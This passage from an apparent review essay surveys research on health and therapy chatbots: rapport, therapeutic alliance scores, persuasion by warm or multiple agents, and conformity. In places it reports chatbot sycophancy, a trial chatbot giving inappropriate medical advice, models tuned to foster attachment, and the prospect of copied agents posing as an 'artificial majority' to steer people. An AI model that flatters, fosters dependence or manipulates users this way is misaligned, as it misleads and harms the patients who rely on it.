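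The relationship also did not protect people from relapse. Activity fell in all three groups in the two weeks after the conversations stopped, and fell most among people who had used the relational version. Bickmore and Picard note that a similar drop often occurs when face-to-face counselling ends, and suggest reducing the conversations gradually.

Most of the users interviewed found Laura repetitive at some point in the month, and a few said this made them less motivated to exercise. A 2012 review, *Active Assistance Technology for Health-Related Behavior Change*, describes a later study in which Bickmore and colleagues made an agent less repetitive and had it tell stories. People used it more, but the effect on the behaviour it was supposed to improve was negative.

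### Laura and older adults

*It's just like you talk to a friend*, by Bickmore, Caruso and colleagues, describes a 2003 study that put Laura in the homes of patients from a Boston geriatric clinic. The 21 participants had an average age of 74, and most had little or no experience with computers. Ten received a touch-screen computer and could talk to Laura every day for two months. The other 11 received a pedometer and leaflets about walking. Average daily steps rose by about 411 each week in the group with Laura and by 84 in the other group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

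The effect on exercise was clearer than in the first study, but it is weaker evidence about the role of the relationship. The study had no plain version of Laura for comparison, so the regular reminders or the walking goals may have caused the effect. The group with Laura also did not become less lonely.

The users rated their relationship with Laura at 6.8 on a scale where 7 meant a close friend. They did not think Laura was human, and the agent regularly reminded them that it was a computer character. Even so, eight of the ten treated it as something between a machine and a person. One said that during a weekend away she "began to feel bad about Laura, stuck in that box".

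Despite this warmth, people did not always use the agent often or get advice that suited them. Many talked to Laura daily in the first week but only once or twice a week by the end, and one woman never switched the computer on, although she said she had. Another complained that Laura kept telling her to walk 10,000 steps, which she could not possibly do. Two people received unrealistic goals because they had mistyped their step counts in the first week.

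### How researchers measure the alliance

The bond scores in the first Laura study came from the Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire for psychotherapy. Its three parts (bond, goals and tasks) come from the psychologist Edward Bordin, who described them in 1979. The full version has 36 statements, 12 for each part. Bickmore and Picard put Laura's name in place of the therapist's:

- **Bond:** "My relationship with Laura is very important to me."
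- **Goals:** "Laura perceives accurately what my goals are."
- **Tasks:** "The things that Laura is asking me to do don't make sense." (Agreeing with this lowers the score.)

People rate each statement from 1 to 7. Researchers either average the ratings, as in the Laura study, or add them for a total between 36 and 252. The three parts overlap a good deal. *Structural and Convergent Properties of Structured Assessment of Protective Factors (SAPROF) Ratings* cites a study of 317 men in treatment, in which the scores for goals and tasks had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the bond score correlated with each at 0.70 or more. Laura's users were therefore somewhat unusual, because their bond scores rose without a clear change in the other two.

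Most studies of therapy chatbots use a shorter version of the questionnaire. As *CARE* (2026) explains, it has 12 statements, four for each part, and researchers average the answers. People usually answer on a scale from 1 to 5, so the scores are not directly comparable with Laura's. A human counsellor and their client can each fill in a nearly identical version, but in chatbot studies researchers have only the user's answers.

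Users often rate their relationship with a chatbot favourably within days. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, surveyed 1,205 people with symptoms of anxiety or depression who had installed the Wysa app within the previous five days. Their average alliance score was 3.64 overall and 3.98 for the bond. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* (2025), a study of another chatbot, Clare, found average bond scores of 3.9 among men and 3.7 among women after three to five days. It counts a bond score of 3.45 or more as high and describes chatbot scores as comparable to those in outpatient psychotherapy.

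The speed is a reason for caution, because in psychotherapy the alliance is thought to take about seven sessions to stabilize. After a few days with an app, people may be rating their hopes as much as their experience. Clare's lonelier users reported especially strong bonds, which fits this explanation, but they may also have had more to gain from the conversations.

### Therabot and Ash

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports the first clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot. Researchers at Dartmouth College advertised on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 US adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use the chatbot, Therabot, and 104 to a waiting list. They had trained Therabot on dialogues between therapists and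 patients based on cognitive behavioural therapy. For four weeks, the app prompted users every day to talk to it. Users could then continue for another four weeks without prompts.

Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder. These percentages measure the change among Therabot users, not the difference between them and the waiting-list group. The users' symptoms also improved significantly more than the waiting-list group's after both four and eight weeks.

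Therabot's average alliance score was 3.59, which the researchers considered similar to scores in outpatient therapy. Scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.27, so some users must have felt little alliance with it. Users sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours with Therabot. They often started conversations themselves, sometimes in the middle of the night. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, took this as a sign that they "were actually forming relationships with Therabot". They may also have been using whatever help was available at that hour.

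The trial is good evidence that Therabot, with its daily prompts and staff supervision, helped people more than waiting did. It cannot show that the alliance was the reason, partly because it did not test a version of Therabot without the warmth. *Blocking the Reflection* also repeats the common criticism that people on a waiting list receive neither the attention nor the hope of improvement that comes with starting a treatment. Staff were involved too, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and correcting 13 inappropriate responses, some of which gave medical advice.

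Hull and colleagues looked more directly at whether a stronger alliance is associated with improvement. They followed 299 US adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used Ash, some for up to a year. The average alliance score after six weeks was 3.96, with 4.09 for the bond, 3.97 for goals and 3.81 for tasks. People who reported a stronger alliance in week 2 tended to improve more by week 6. Early alliance accounted for about 9% of the differences in depression and 11% of those in anxiety.

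That association is real but limited, and it could run in the other direction, because people who already feel better after two weeks may think more highly of the chatbot. The study had no control group, and some of its authors work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash. Participants' experiences also varied widely despite the high average scores. Depression and anxiety fell considerably on average, but the researchers classed 57% of participants as non-responders.

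### A relationship or a projection?

Researchers disagree about what these questionnaires measure when one of the parties is a machine. Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?*, reviewed 28 studies and proposed a digital therapeutic alliance made up of Bordin's three parts, the user's engagement, and whatever helps or hinders it. Bordin's definition gives this idea some support. *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* points out that he wrote of an alliance with a "change agent" and thought it could arise outside therapy. In the 28 studies, however, some users felt reassured and connected, while others struggled to form a bond because the conversation kept going wrong.

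The main objection is that a chatbot contributes nothing real to the relationship. *A bridge, not a destination* raises the possibility that users project qualities such as care onto a system that cannot return them. Cadena, Walther and Brünahl (2026), in *From Alliance to Nexus*, add that current chatbots cannot really agree with anyone, because they are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A chatbot that accepts whatever goal the user suggests is only repeating the user's goal back. A human therapist sometimes challenges the client, which strains the alliance, and repairing it can make it stronger.

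This is a serious problem because the questionnaires are worded so that a chatbot can score well by approving whatever the user suggests. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* reports a trial of a chatbot for people with relationship problems, in which one questionnaire statement read "The chatbot and I were working towards mutually agreed upon goals". A user could honestly give this the highest rating if the chatbot had approved their every suggestion, even though it would have approved the opposite goal just as readily.

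Cadena and colleagues therefore want researchers to use alliance questionnaires only for systems that can challenge users and repair the damage afterwards, which in their view no current chatbot can do. This restriction is too strict, because they also believe that the risk of dependence is greatest with today's supportive chatbots, which gives researchers good reason to ask how attached people feel to these chatbots. The questionnaires can measure that attachment, as long as nobody takes a high score as proof that the chatbot shares the user's goals or understands her.

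Feeling a bond with an agent can also affect people whether or not the agent feels anything in return. One of Laura's users did not know whether the character had feelings or cared about them, but said "it worked for me and I'm happy". In a 2026 survey, *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, people who reported a stronger alliance with a chatbot used it more often, though not for longer at a time. The survey cannot show which led to the other.

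*Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026) analysed Reddit posts about using AI for mental health. People were much more likely to write positively about the AI if they felt it fitted their goals and helped with the task, but the strength of their bond with it made hardly any difference. Posts that combined a strong bond with negative feelings often described addiction or emotional dependence.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) provides stronger evidence from randomised trials with 3,534 people. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of language models to make them seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less and less, but showed growing signs of attachment and became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They also came to see the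 AI more as a friend and less as a tool. Moderately relationship-seeking models produced the most enjoyment and attachment, so a designer who wants users to become attached would not need to make an agent as affectionate as possible.

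## Whether rapport makes advice more persuasive

Elena's attachment to her agent matters more if it changes what the agent can persuade her to do. Designers of relational agents have often assumed that it does, because people seem readier to take advice from someone they like. Experiments that varied an agent's friendliness while keeping its arguments the same have produced conflicting results. In some, the friendlier agent was less persuasive, while in others people believed it more, even when it was wrong.

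The assumption that rapport makes advice more persuasive comes partly from research on human contact. Schulman and Bickmore, in *Persuading Users through Counseling Dialogue with a Conversational Agent*, cite an experiment in which people were more likely to grant a stranger's request after merely sitting in a room with that person briefly. In another, people were more willing to help a charity if the person making the request first asked how they were feeling. Youngme Moon's self-disclosing computer also made people more likely to buy a product. But agreeing to a small request is different from changing one's mind about a health habit, because most people already have opinions about and experience with health habits.

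### Small talk before exercise advice

In 2009 Schulman and Bickmore tested the assumption on 47 people, most of them under 25, recruited around Northeastern University in Boston and through online advertisements. Each person talked to a computer agent called Elizabeth about exercise. Some saw an animated character that spoke and gestured, and others only read text.

The researchers also varied the introduction. In the plain version, the agent gave its name and ended the first conversation after four turns. In the social version, it lasted about 20 turns. The agent asked how the person was, made small talk, mentioned that it was "only a couple of years old" and asked how it felt to talk to a computer character. Everyone then had the same persuasive conversation of about 30 turns, in which the agent argued, for example, that exercise relieves stress and improves mood.

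Before and after the persuasive conversation, participants ranked ten considerations by how much each would matter in deciding whether to start exercising. Schulman and Bickmore turned the rankings into a score from 1 to 10, which rose as people gave more weight to the agent's arguments. The table shows the average change in each group.

| Agent | Without social dialogue | With social dialogue |
|---|---|---|
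| Text only | 0.41 (13 people) | 0.20 (12 people) |
| Animated character | 0.83 (9 people) | -0.03 (13 people) |

Schulman and Bickmore predicted that small talk would make the agent more persuasive, but participants' attitudes changed significantly less with it (p = 0.03). The animated character had the most effect without small talk and none with it. However, those groups had only nine and 13 people, and the statistical test did not show that small talk reduced attitude change more with the character than with text. The two text groups ended with almost the same score (6.92 and 6.99), and the one with small talk changed less mainly because it had started higher.

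Participants completed the bond part of the Working Alliance Inventory before the persuasive conversation. Social dialogue did not detectably strengthen the bond. People with a stronger bond did not change their attitudes more (the correlation was -0.14, which could easily be due to chance), but they did tend to rate the agent and its arguments more highly, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.50.

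These ratings were a poor guide to persuasion. People who had chatted with the animated character gave its arguments the highest rating, 6.56 out of 7, yet on average their attitudes did not change. Choosing a design by how convincing users said it was would therefore have favored the version that changed their minds least. The physiotherapy robot's persuasiveness scores came from the same kind of rating.

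Schulman and Bickmore offer several explanations. A single conversation may be too short to form a bond, so social dialogue may suit only longer programmes. Exercise also matters to people personally, so under the elaboration likelihood model they should weigh the arguments and pay less attention to whether they like the speaker. In interviews, several participants said they had ranked the statements by their own experience or by what motivated them.

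That would explain why small talk didn't help, but not why it did harm. To explain the harm, Schulman and Bickmore cite other researchers' suggestion that a brief friendly exchange can backfire when a decision matters to people. They did not test this by comparing important and unimportant topics. They also measured how much participants enjoyed thinking problems through, which might affect how closely someone follows an argument. It made no significant difference, but with 47 participants they could have missed an effect.

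Their last explanation is that small talk may seem natural from an animated character, which can use gestures and facial expressions, but out of place in text. This fits how people rated the arguments but not how much their attitudes changed, since attitudes changed least with the animated character that made small talk.

### A warm assistant that disagrees with experts

A much larger experiment also found no persuasive advantage for warmth, though it was not about health. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK to judge a flood defence project in an invented city. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

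They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. A patient whose chatbot disagrees with her doctor is in a similar position, although she has far more at stake.

The assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone. The warm version added greetings, emojis and praise such as "Great question". The tailored version referred to the person's job, studies or hobbies and drew analogies from them. A third version did both, and a neutral version did neither. Afterwards, all participants rated the experts and decided on the budget again.

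| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Share of initial approvers who then rejected the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% |

The neutral, untailored assistant weakened confidence in the experts the most. Adding warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive (standardised effect -0.150, p = 0.031), as did adding tailoring alone (-0.148, p = 0.033), each by about seven points on the confidence scale. The interaction between warmth and tailoring was positive (0.203, p = 0.017), and the assistant with both did not differ detectably from the neutral, untailored one.

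Warmth may not have weakened the assistant's effect, however. It reduced the effect by 1.9 points on average across the tailored and untailored versions, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.8. The effects of each cue alone were also smaller than the study could reliably detect, so another sample might show a different pattern. It is safer to conclude that warmth gave the assistant no large advantage.

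Neither cue detectably affected people's final decisions. The standardised effects were -0.042 for warmth (p = 0.607), -0.011 for tailoring (p = 0.900) and 0.081 for their interaction (p = 0.438). Whichever assistant they had, more than half of the people who had first approved the budget later rejected it. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. Every participant talked to an assistant, so the experiment can't show how many would have switched just by thinking again. But such one-sided movement suggests that the arguments had a large influence, whether or not the assistant used emojis.

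Yazan and colleagues suggest that the emojis made the assistant seem less competent, or that the praise and personal references made people suspect it was trying to persuade them. The analogies, which had nothing to do with flood risk, may also have diluted the arguments. These explanations are untested because the researchers did not ask participants how relevant or manipulative the answers seemed. They could rule out answer length as the explanation for the interaction, because tailoring added about 21 words to both the warm and the neutral versions but reduced persuasion only in the neutral one.

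The comparison was also between a fairly friendly assistant and a friendlier one. Participants rated the neutral versions 4.5 out of 7 for warmth and the warm versions 5.4. A cold or rude assistant might have done worse than either.

### Facts without a conversation

If people are persuaded mainly by arguments, removing the arguments should reduce persuasion more than removing the opportunity for rapport. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this in *Just the Facts*, which reports two experiments with 2,193 US adults who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and their reasons for believing it, then talked to a language model that argued against it.

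In the first experiment, the standard conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The reduction was only 3.8 points when the researchers instructed the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning. That version used more stories, analogies and examples, but these did not make up for the missing facts. A model instructed to inform people without trying to persuade them reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard one. Telling participants that they were in a debate with the AI did not detectably weaken the effect (11.9 points).

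The second experiment replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the person's reasons. The message reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about an unrelated subject. It left no time to build rapport, yet the researchers estimated that it kept 79% of the conversation's effect. The rest may have come from rapport, from the opportunity to answer objections, or from random variation.

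In the debate version, Costello and colleagues changed what participants expected but not the model's instructions, so they did not test a cold or hostile model. The comparisons in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so they could have missed a modest benefit from friendliness. The results are still good evidence that a model can change a firmly held belief without much of a relationship, provided it has relevant facts.

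### False claims in a conversational style

The agents discussed so far gave people arguments to weigh. Health chatbots also give answers that users cannot easily judge, and a friendly style seems to have more influence in those cases. In Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, 477 people tried what they believed was a new AI health assistant. Each person submitted one question from a list and received false information, as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. One answer presented ginger as potentially more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

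The researchers randomly varied whether the assistant's style was more or less conversational. People who received the more conversational answers found the false information more credible. Liao and Sundar also gave participants one of four arrangements for checking it:

- no means of verification;
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect;
- a verification button that they had to click before continuing;
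- a verification button that they could click if they wished.

The warning icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Those who clicked a button to check the answer did become more sceptical and were less likely to accept the false claims, but just under half clicked when it was optional.

The required button gives a fairer test of the effect of checking, because everyone who had it needed to click it. People who chose to click the optional button may already have been more doubtful, which could partly explain their lower trust. Either button might also work differently outside an experiment. For example, someone who uses a health chatbot every day might soon click through a required check without reading it.

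The experiment measured what people thought of one answer immediately after reading it. Rating the ginger claim as more credible is very different from refusing chemotherapy. And because all the answers were false, the experiment cannot show whether a conversational style makes falsehoods in particular more believable, or any answer.

In a second experiment, reported in *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions on subjects such as geography and law. A chatbot suggested the right answer to three of the questions, chosen at random, and a wrong answer to the other three. The warm version began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended by offering to explore the topic further.

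People's odds of choosing a wrong answer were about twice as high when the warm chatbot suggested it as when the neutral chatbot did (a log-odds estimate of 0.72, p = 0.030). For correct suggestions, the estimate was almost as large (0.66) but not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

The two estimates are too close to suggest that warmth increases acceptance of wrong answers more than right ones, though Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers. Warmth more likely makes people somewhat readier to accept whatever the chatbot suggests, which would help them when it is right and hurt them when it is wrong. The harm is uncertain, because when the chatbot suggested a wrong answer, people using the warm version did not score detectably worse than those using the neutral one. Some users of the neutral chatbot may have rejected its wrong answer but picked another wrong one.

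Participants could check the answers elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Their habits varied little across the six questions, with 82 people visiting at least one website that was not an AI tool for every question and 63 for none. Warmth did not detectably change how often people checked, but those who trusted chatbots more in general checked less. An optional button like Liao and Sundar's may therefore help these more trusting users least, although they need it most.

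Checking did not always help either. Visits to other AI tools predicted more correct answers, but visits to ordinary websites did not. The researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict and had taken the wrong options from misleading search results. A patient who looks up a disputed remedy may also find conflicting or misleading information.

### Does trust explain the effect?

Designers who build rapport often expect that friendliness will make people trust the agent and that trust will make them follow its advice. Researchers call trust a mediator if friendliness raises trust and the added trust changes what people believe or do.

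In the flood experiment, neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed emotional or competent trust in the assistant. Yazan and colleagues measured emotional trust as how secure and comfortable people felt about relying on the assistant, and competent trust as how honest and unbiased they thought it was. The combined indirect effect through trust on confidence in the experts was close to zero, at -0.007 for warmth and -0.006 for tailoring.

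Trust was still related to persuasion. People with more competent trust lost more confidence in the experts and were more likely to reject the budget. But among people with the same level of competent trust, those with more emotional trust lost less confidence in the experts. Emotional trust is closer to rapport than competent trust is, so this second result is the opposite of what the chain predicts. However, the researchers measured trust only after people had made their final decision, and some may have adjusted their opinion of the assistant to fit that decision.

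People who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less, but they also relied on it and were more likely to reject the budget after talking to it. They may have found its arguments good enough to act on, regardless of how honest they thought it was, or they may have overestimated their ability to judge those arguments.

A charity experiment shows that the link between trust and behaviour can be misleading. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in the EU and the UK talk for three minutes with a chatbot raising money for an invented wildlife charity. The chatbot had one of eight personalities, each either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then chose how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

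The eight chatbot personalities did not differ significantly in how much money they raised (p = 0.07). Participants found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent but gave them slightly more, a difference of borderline statistical significance. But across all participants, each extra point of trust was associated with giving €0.97 more, each point of perceived competence with €0.92 more and, in a separate analysis, each point of closeness to the chatbot with €1.00 more.

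Despite these correlations, making the chatbot less trustworthy did not reduce donations. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to give, so the correlations could have arisen because those who gave generously wanted to think well of it. Trust might still have had some effect. Pessimism lowered trust and perceived competence so little that, on the researchers' figures, donations would have fallen by only about 50 cents, and something else about the pessimistic appeals could have made up for that.

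In Genç and colleagues' experiment, pessimistic chatbots worsened people's mood, but people in a worse mood gave less. This does not fit well with their warning that pessimistic language may work by making people feel bad enough to comply. The experiment also provides little evidence about authority, because only 59% of people in a separate check could tell whether a chatbot was authoritative or submissive.

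Better evidence that trust matters comes from Costello and colleagues, who measured it before the conversation. They combined one of their new experiments with two earlier ones, with 2,594 people in total. Each extra point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a further drop of about 2.1 points in conspiracy belief. Even people with fairly low trust reduced their belief by 10.7 points more than those who had chatted about something else, so trust seems to help a little without being necessary. But the experiments measured people's existing trust in AI in general, so they do not show that an agent can gain influence by building trust during a conversation.

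General trust in chatbots can also help or harm the same person. In the experiment with factual questions, people who trusted chatbots more gave more correct answers when the chatbot was right and fewer when it was wrong.

Liao and Sundar found that a conversational style raised trust, but they have explained this in two ways. Their journal article attributes it to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. An earlier conference abstract about the experiment attributes it to social presence, the sense of being with someone. Both explanations may be true. The researchers randomised the assistant's style, not what people assumed about machines, so it is hard to tell which perception made the false claims more credible.

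### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that participants in these experiments had only brief contact with an agent, whereas people may use a health app for months. Schulman and Bickmore thought that social dialogue might help over a longer relationship, but none of these experiments compared one session with many. The month-long test of Laura gives their idea little support, because the relational version produced a stronger bond but no more exercise. That test did not measure whether users became more willing to believe what Laura told them, so a long relationship could still affect whether they believe claims they cannot check.

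The experiment with factual questions directly compared true and false advice, and warmth had a similar estimated effect on both. So whether the advice was true probably doesn't explain why warmth helped the chatbot there but not in the flood experiment.

What each study measured explains more. In Schulman and Bickmore's study, the group whose attitudes did not change rated the arguments highest. In the flood experiment, the assistant's style affected participants' confidence in the experts but had no detectable effect on their decisions. Liao and Sundar measured credibility and trust, so their participants might have believed the conversational assistant more without being more willing to act on its advice. This cannot be the whole explanation, because people in the factual experiment did act on the warm chatbot's suggestions when choosing their answers, and they were paid for correct ones.

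The experiments also made their agents friendly in different ways. Schulman and Bickmore added small talk before the advice, Yazan's team added praise and emojis to the advice, and Liao and Sundar made the answers more conversational. Nobody has compared these styles in one experiment. But Yazan's team used almost the same kind of warmth in both of its studies and got different results, so the style of friendliness cannot explain all the differences in results.

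The tasks in those two studies were very different. In the flood experiment, people had read the experts' assessment and could compare it with the assistant's arguments. In the factual one, they often had little to go on except the chatbot's answer and whatever they could find online. Friendliness may have more influence when people have no good way to judge the advice. That would fit both the findings on false health claims and the small role of rapport in experiments where people had facts, arguments or their own experience to weigh.

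Yazan and colleagues similarly suggest that warmth matters mainly when people are uncertain. This is plausible but untested, and the flood experiment does not quite fit it. Its participants knew nothing about the invented project and had nothing at stake. Under the elaboration likelihood model, a likeable manner should matter most in those conditions. A proper test would vary both how friendly the agent is and how easily people can judge its advice.

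If the suggestion is right, Elena's fondness for her agent will have little effect on whether she follows its advice to walk to work, because she can tell for herself whether walking suits her. Her fondness could matter more when she asks whether a herbal supplement is safe with her blood pressure tablets. She has no experience to compare the answer with, and if she trusts the agent, she may not check the answer elsewhere.

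## How peer pressure enters health advice

People who cannot judge advice for themselves often look at what others do. If Elena cannot tell whether the herbal supplement is safe with her tablets, hearing that other patients take it may reassure her. A health agent can bring other people, or imitations of them, into the conversation. It can play a peer and make a choice before she does, or tell her what people like her do. A developer can also have several agents agree with one another, or have one of them change its answer while she watches. She may go along with any of these because she treats it as evidence (informational conformity) or because disagreeing is uncomfortable (normative conformity), and experiments often cannot separate the two.

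### An agent that chooses first

The conference abstract *Hey Siri, I'll Have What You're Having* describes an experiment in which 92 university students chose between snacks, such as fruit or chocolate, and between drinks, such as water or a soft drink. One group chose during a voice call with what sounded like a computer. The call began with general questions unrelated to health, and then the computer voice chose a snack before the student did. A second group had the same call with a human voice, and a third wrote their answers on paper.

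Students went along with the computer voice's healthy choices about as much as with the human voice's, and both groups did so significantly more than the paper group. The abstract gives no effect sizes. With only about 30 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference between the two voices.

The computer voice was a researcher speaking from another room, so the result concerns a person who sounds artificial, not a working chatbot. Unlike the other groups, the paper group had nobody choosing before them and nobody listening. Some people may pick fruit over chocolate just because someone can hear them. Adding a group in which the voice asked about snacks but chose none itself would have shown how much being heard mattered.

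An experiment with robots found much less conformity among adults. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated Asch's line-matching task with 60 adults, who did it alone, with three people working for the researchers, or with three small humanoid robots. Each group of three gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. Adults made more mistakes on those rounds when they sat with people, and 83% of their wrong answers matched the group's, but the robots had no detectable effect.

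Children aged seven to nine did go along with the robots. Among the 43 children tested, those who sat with the robots were less accurate than those who worked alone on the 12 rounds in which the robots answered wrongly, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots' answers. They did no worse on the other six rounds, so the robots had not simply distracted them. The study did not test children with human peers, so it doesn't show whether a robot influences a child as much as another child would.

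The children may have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots in. Vollmer and colleagues reply that this would still be social pressure, since every robot belongs to someone and may stand in for its owner. Similarly, if a hospital gives Elena a health agent, she may find it harder to disagree with because she connects it with her doctors.

Participants made different kinds of judgement in the two experiments, which may explain why adults followed the computer voice but not the robots. They could easily see which line was longer, but choosing a snack had no correct answer, and they risked little by accepting a suggestion of fruit. The robots were also small, and adults may not have seen them as peers. Most health choices are more like choosing a snack than comparing lines because the answer is seldom obvious, but a patient usually has more at stake than a student choosing a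 drink.

### Several agents that agree

A developer can easily add more agents to a conversation. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) had more than 90 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The agents took the person's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. Everyone heard the same prepared arguments, divided among the agents in their group, so any extra influence in the larger groups came from the number of agents, not their arguments.

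When three agents disagreed with a person, they shifted the person's opinion towards their side by about 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 6. People who talked to a single opposing agent moved about 0.2 points away from its side. Five opposing agents were not detectably more persuasive than one. When the agents agreed with the person, opinions became more extreme with five agents than with three, but neither group differed significantly from people who talked to one.

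Only 3% of people with one agent said they had felt any pressure to agree, compared with 12% with three agents and 20% with five, or one, four and six people respectively. Questionnaire ratings of felt pressure also rose, from 3.1 out of 7 with one agent to 3.8 with five on one topic, and from 2.9 to 3.7 on the other. One participant said the agents seemed to be "in a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". However, the number of agents did not detectably affect how much people treated the agents' opinions as information. Song and colleagues suggest that people may see several agents as one system repeating itself, so that extra agents add pressure but don't make the opinions more credible.

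Song and colleagues suggest that five opposing agents put so much pressure on people that they resisted to protect their freedom of choice, but they did not test this explanation. People in the five-agent group were also about seven years younger on average than the others, and younger people in that group tended to report more pressure. By the researchers' estimate, a seven-year difference would add about a quarter of a point to reported pressure, so age could explain some of the increase but probably not most of it.

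A second experiment used questions with right answers. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people in Japan to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to see their partner again. Each person judged 50 cases of one kind. For each case, they made a prediction, read advice from one, three or five AIs with a short explanation from each, and then made a final decision. Every AI was right in 70% of cases, compared with about 64% for people's first guesses.

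With three AIs instead of one, people's final accuracy rose from about 71% to 74% in the income task and from about 64% to 68% in the dating task, with no clear difference for reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task. People's decisions depended more on whether the AIs agreed than on how many there were. The table shows how often people who had disagreed with the majority of a five-AI panel switched to the majority's answer.

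| AIs in the majority | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four of five | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three of five | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A single dissenting AI clearly reduced switching in the reoffending and dating tasks, but the smaller drop in the income task could be due to chance. One dissenter also greatly reduced conformity in Asch's experiments.

When the AIs were wrong, people were more likely to keep a right answer if the AIs disagreed with each other. In the income task with three AIs, people who started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time when the panel was unanimously wrong, compared with 60% when one AI disagreed with the other two. But dissent also made people less likely to follow good advice. Those who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 90% of the time when the panel was unanimous, compared with 46% when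 it was split.

The disagreements in Tsuchiya and Baba's study arose naturally from differences between the models. The models probably agreed more often on easier cases, so comparing unanimous and split panels does not isolate the effect of dissent. Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because such panels were right more often than a single AI. Many people seem to have reasoned this way. They reported little pressure (between about 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6), and panels of three or five did not make them feel significantly more pressure than a single AI did. Giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone did not change how often people followed them.

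Neither experiment tested health advice, but health questions can resemble those in both. There is a right answer to whether a supplement interacts with Elena's tablets, and she might reasonably give weight to several independent sources that agree. But how many side effects she should accept for a lower risk of stroke depends partly on what she values. Five agents that agree can tell her little about that, but they may still make her feel alone if she disagrees.

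Agreement is good evidence only if the sources could have disagreed. Five chatbot characters that run on the same model with the same instructions amount to one opinion, even if their names and faces differ. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could copy AIs at scale to create an "artificial majority" and use it to steer people, which would be much harder with human advisers.

Agents that explain their answers may influence people more than agents that only state them. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral judgements, people conformed to an AI that explained its answers about as much as to a human majority, while an AI that gave answers alone had little influence. The study interprets this as people genuinely changing their minds. If a health agent invents a majority, a patient might therefore ignore a list of votes but take notice of several well-argued messages, even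 if one model wrote them all.

A user might not know that the messages she reads came from a model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied groups that mixed people with language-model agents. Over 40 rounds, random pairs of members described an abstract shape and saw how similar their descriptions were, without learning who their partner was. People at first avoided wording they thought was AI-generated, but began to adopt it as it came closer to the group's wording. When agents made up a third of the group, they contributed about 61% of the words in the final shared description.

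The agents had this influence partly because they described the shape in similar ways from the start and changed their wording less than people did. The players had a strong reason to match their partners, and adopting someone's word for a shape is much easier than adopting their view of a drug. But people in an online patient group also pick up the group's way of talking about a treatment. A minority of undisclosed agents that all call a side effect "poisoning" might influence how everyone else talks about it.

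### An agent that changes its mind

The agents in these experiments never changed their positions. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) instead tested an agent that starts out doubtful and is then persuaded. They recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site for a text chat about eating regular or balanced meals. One agent argued for better eating over five turns. In three of the four groups, a second agent called Yuu joined as a fellow listener.

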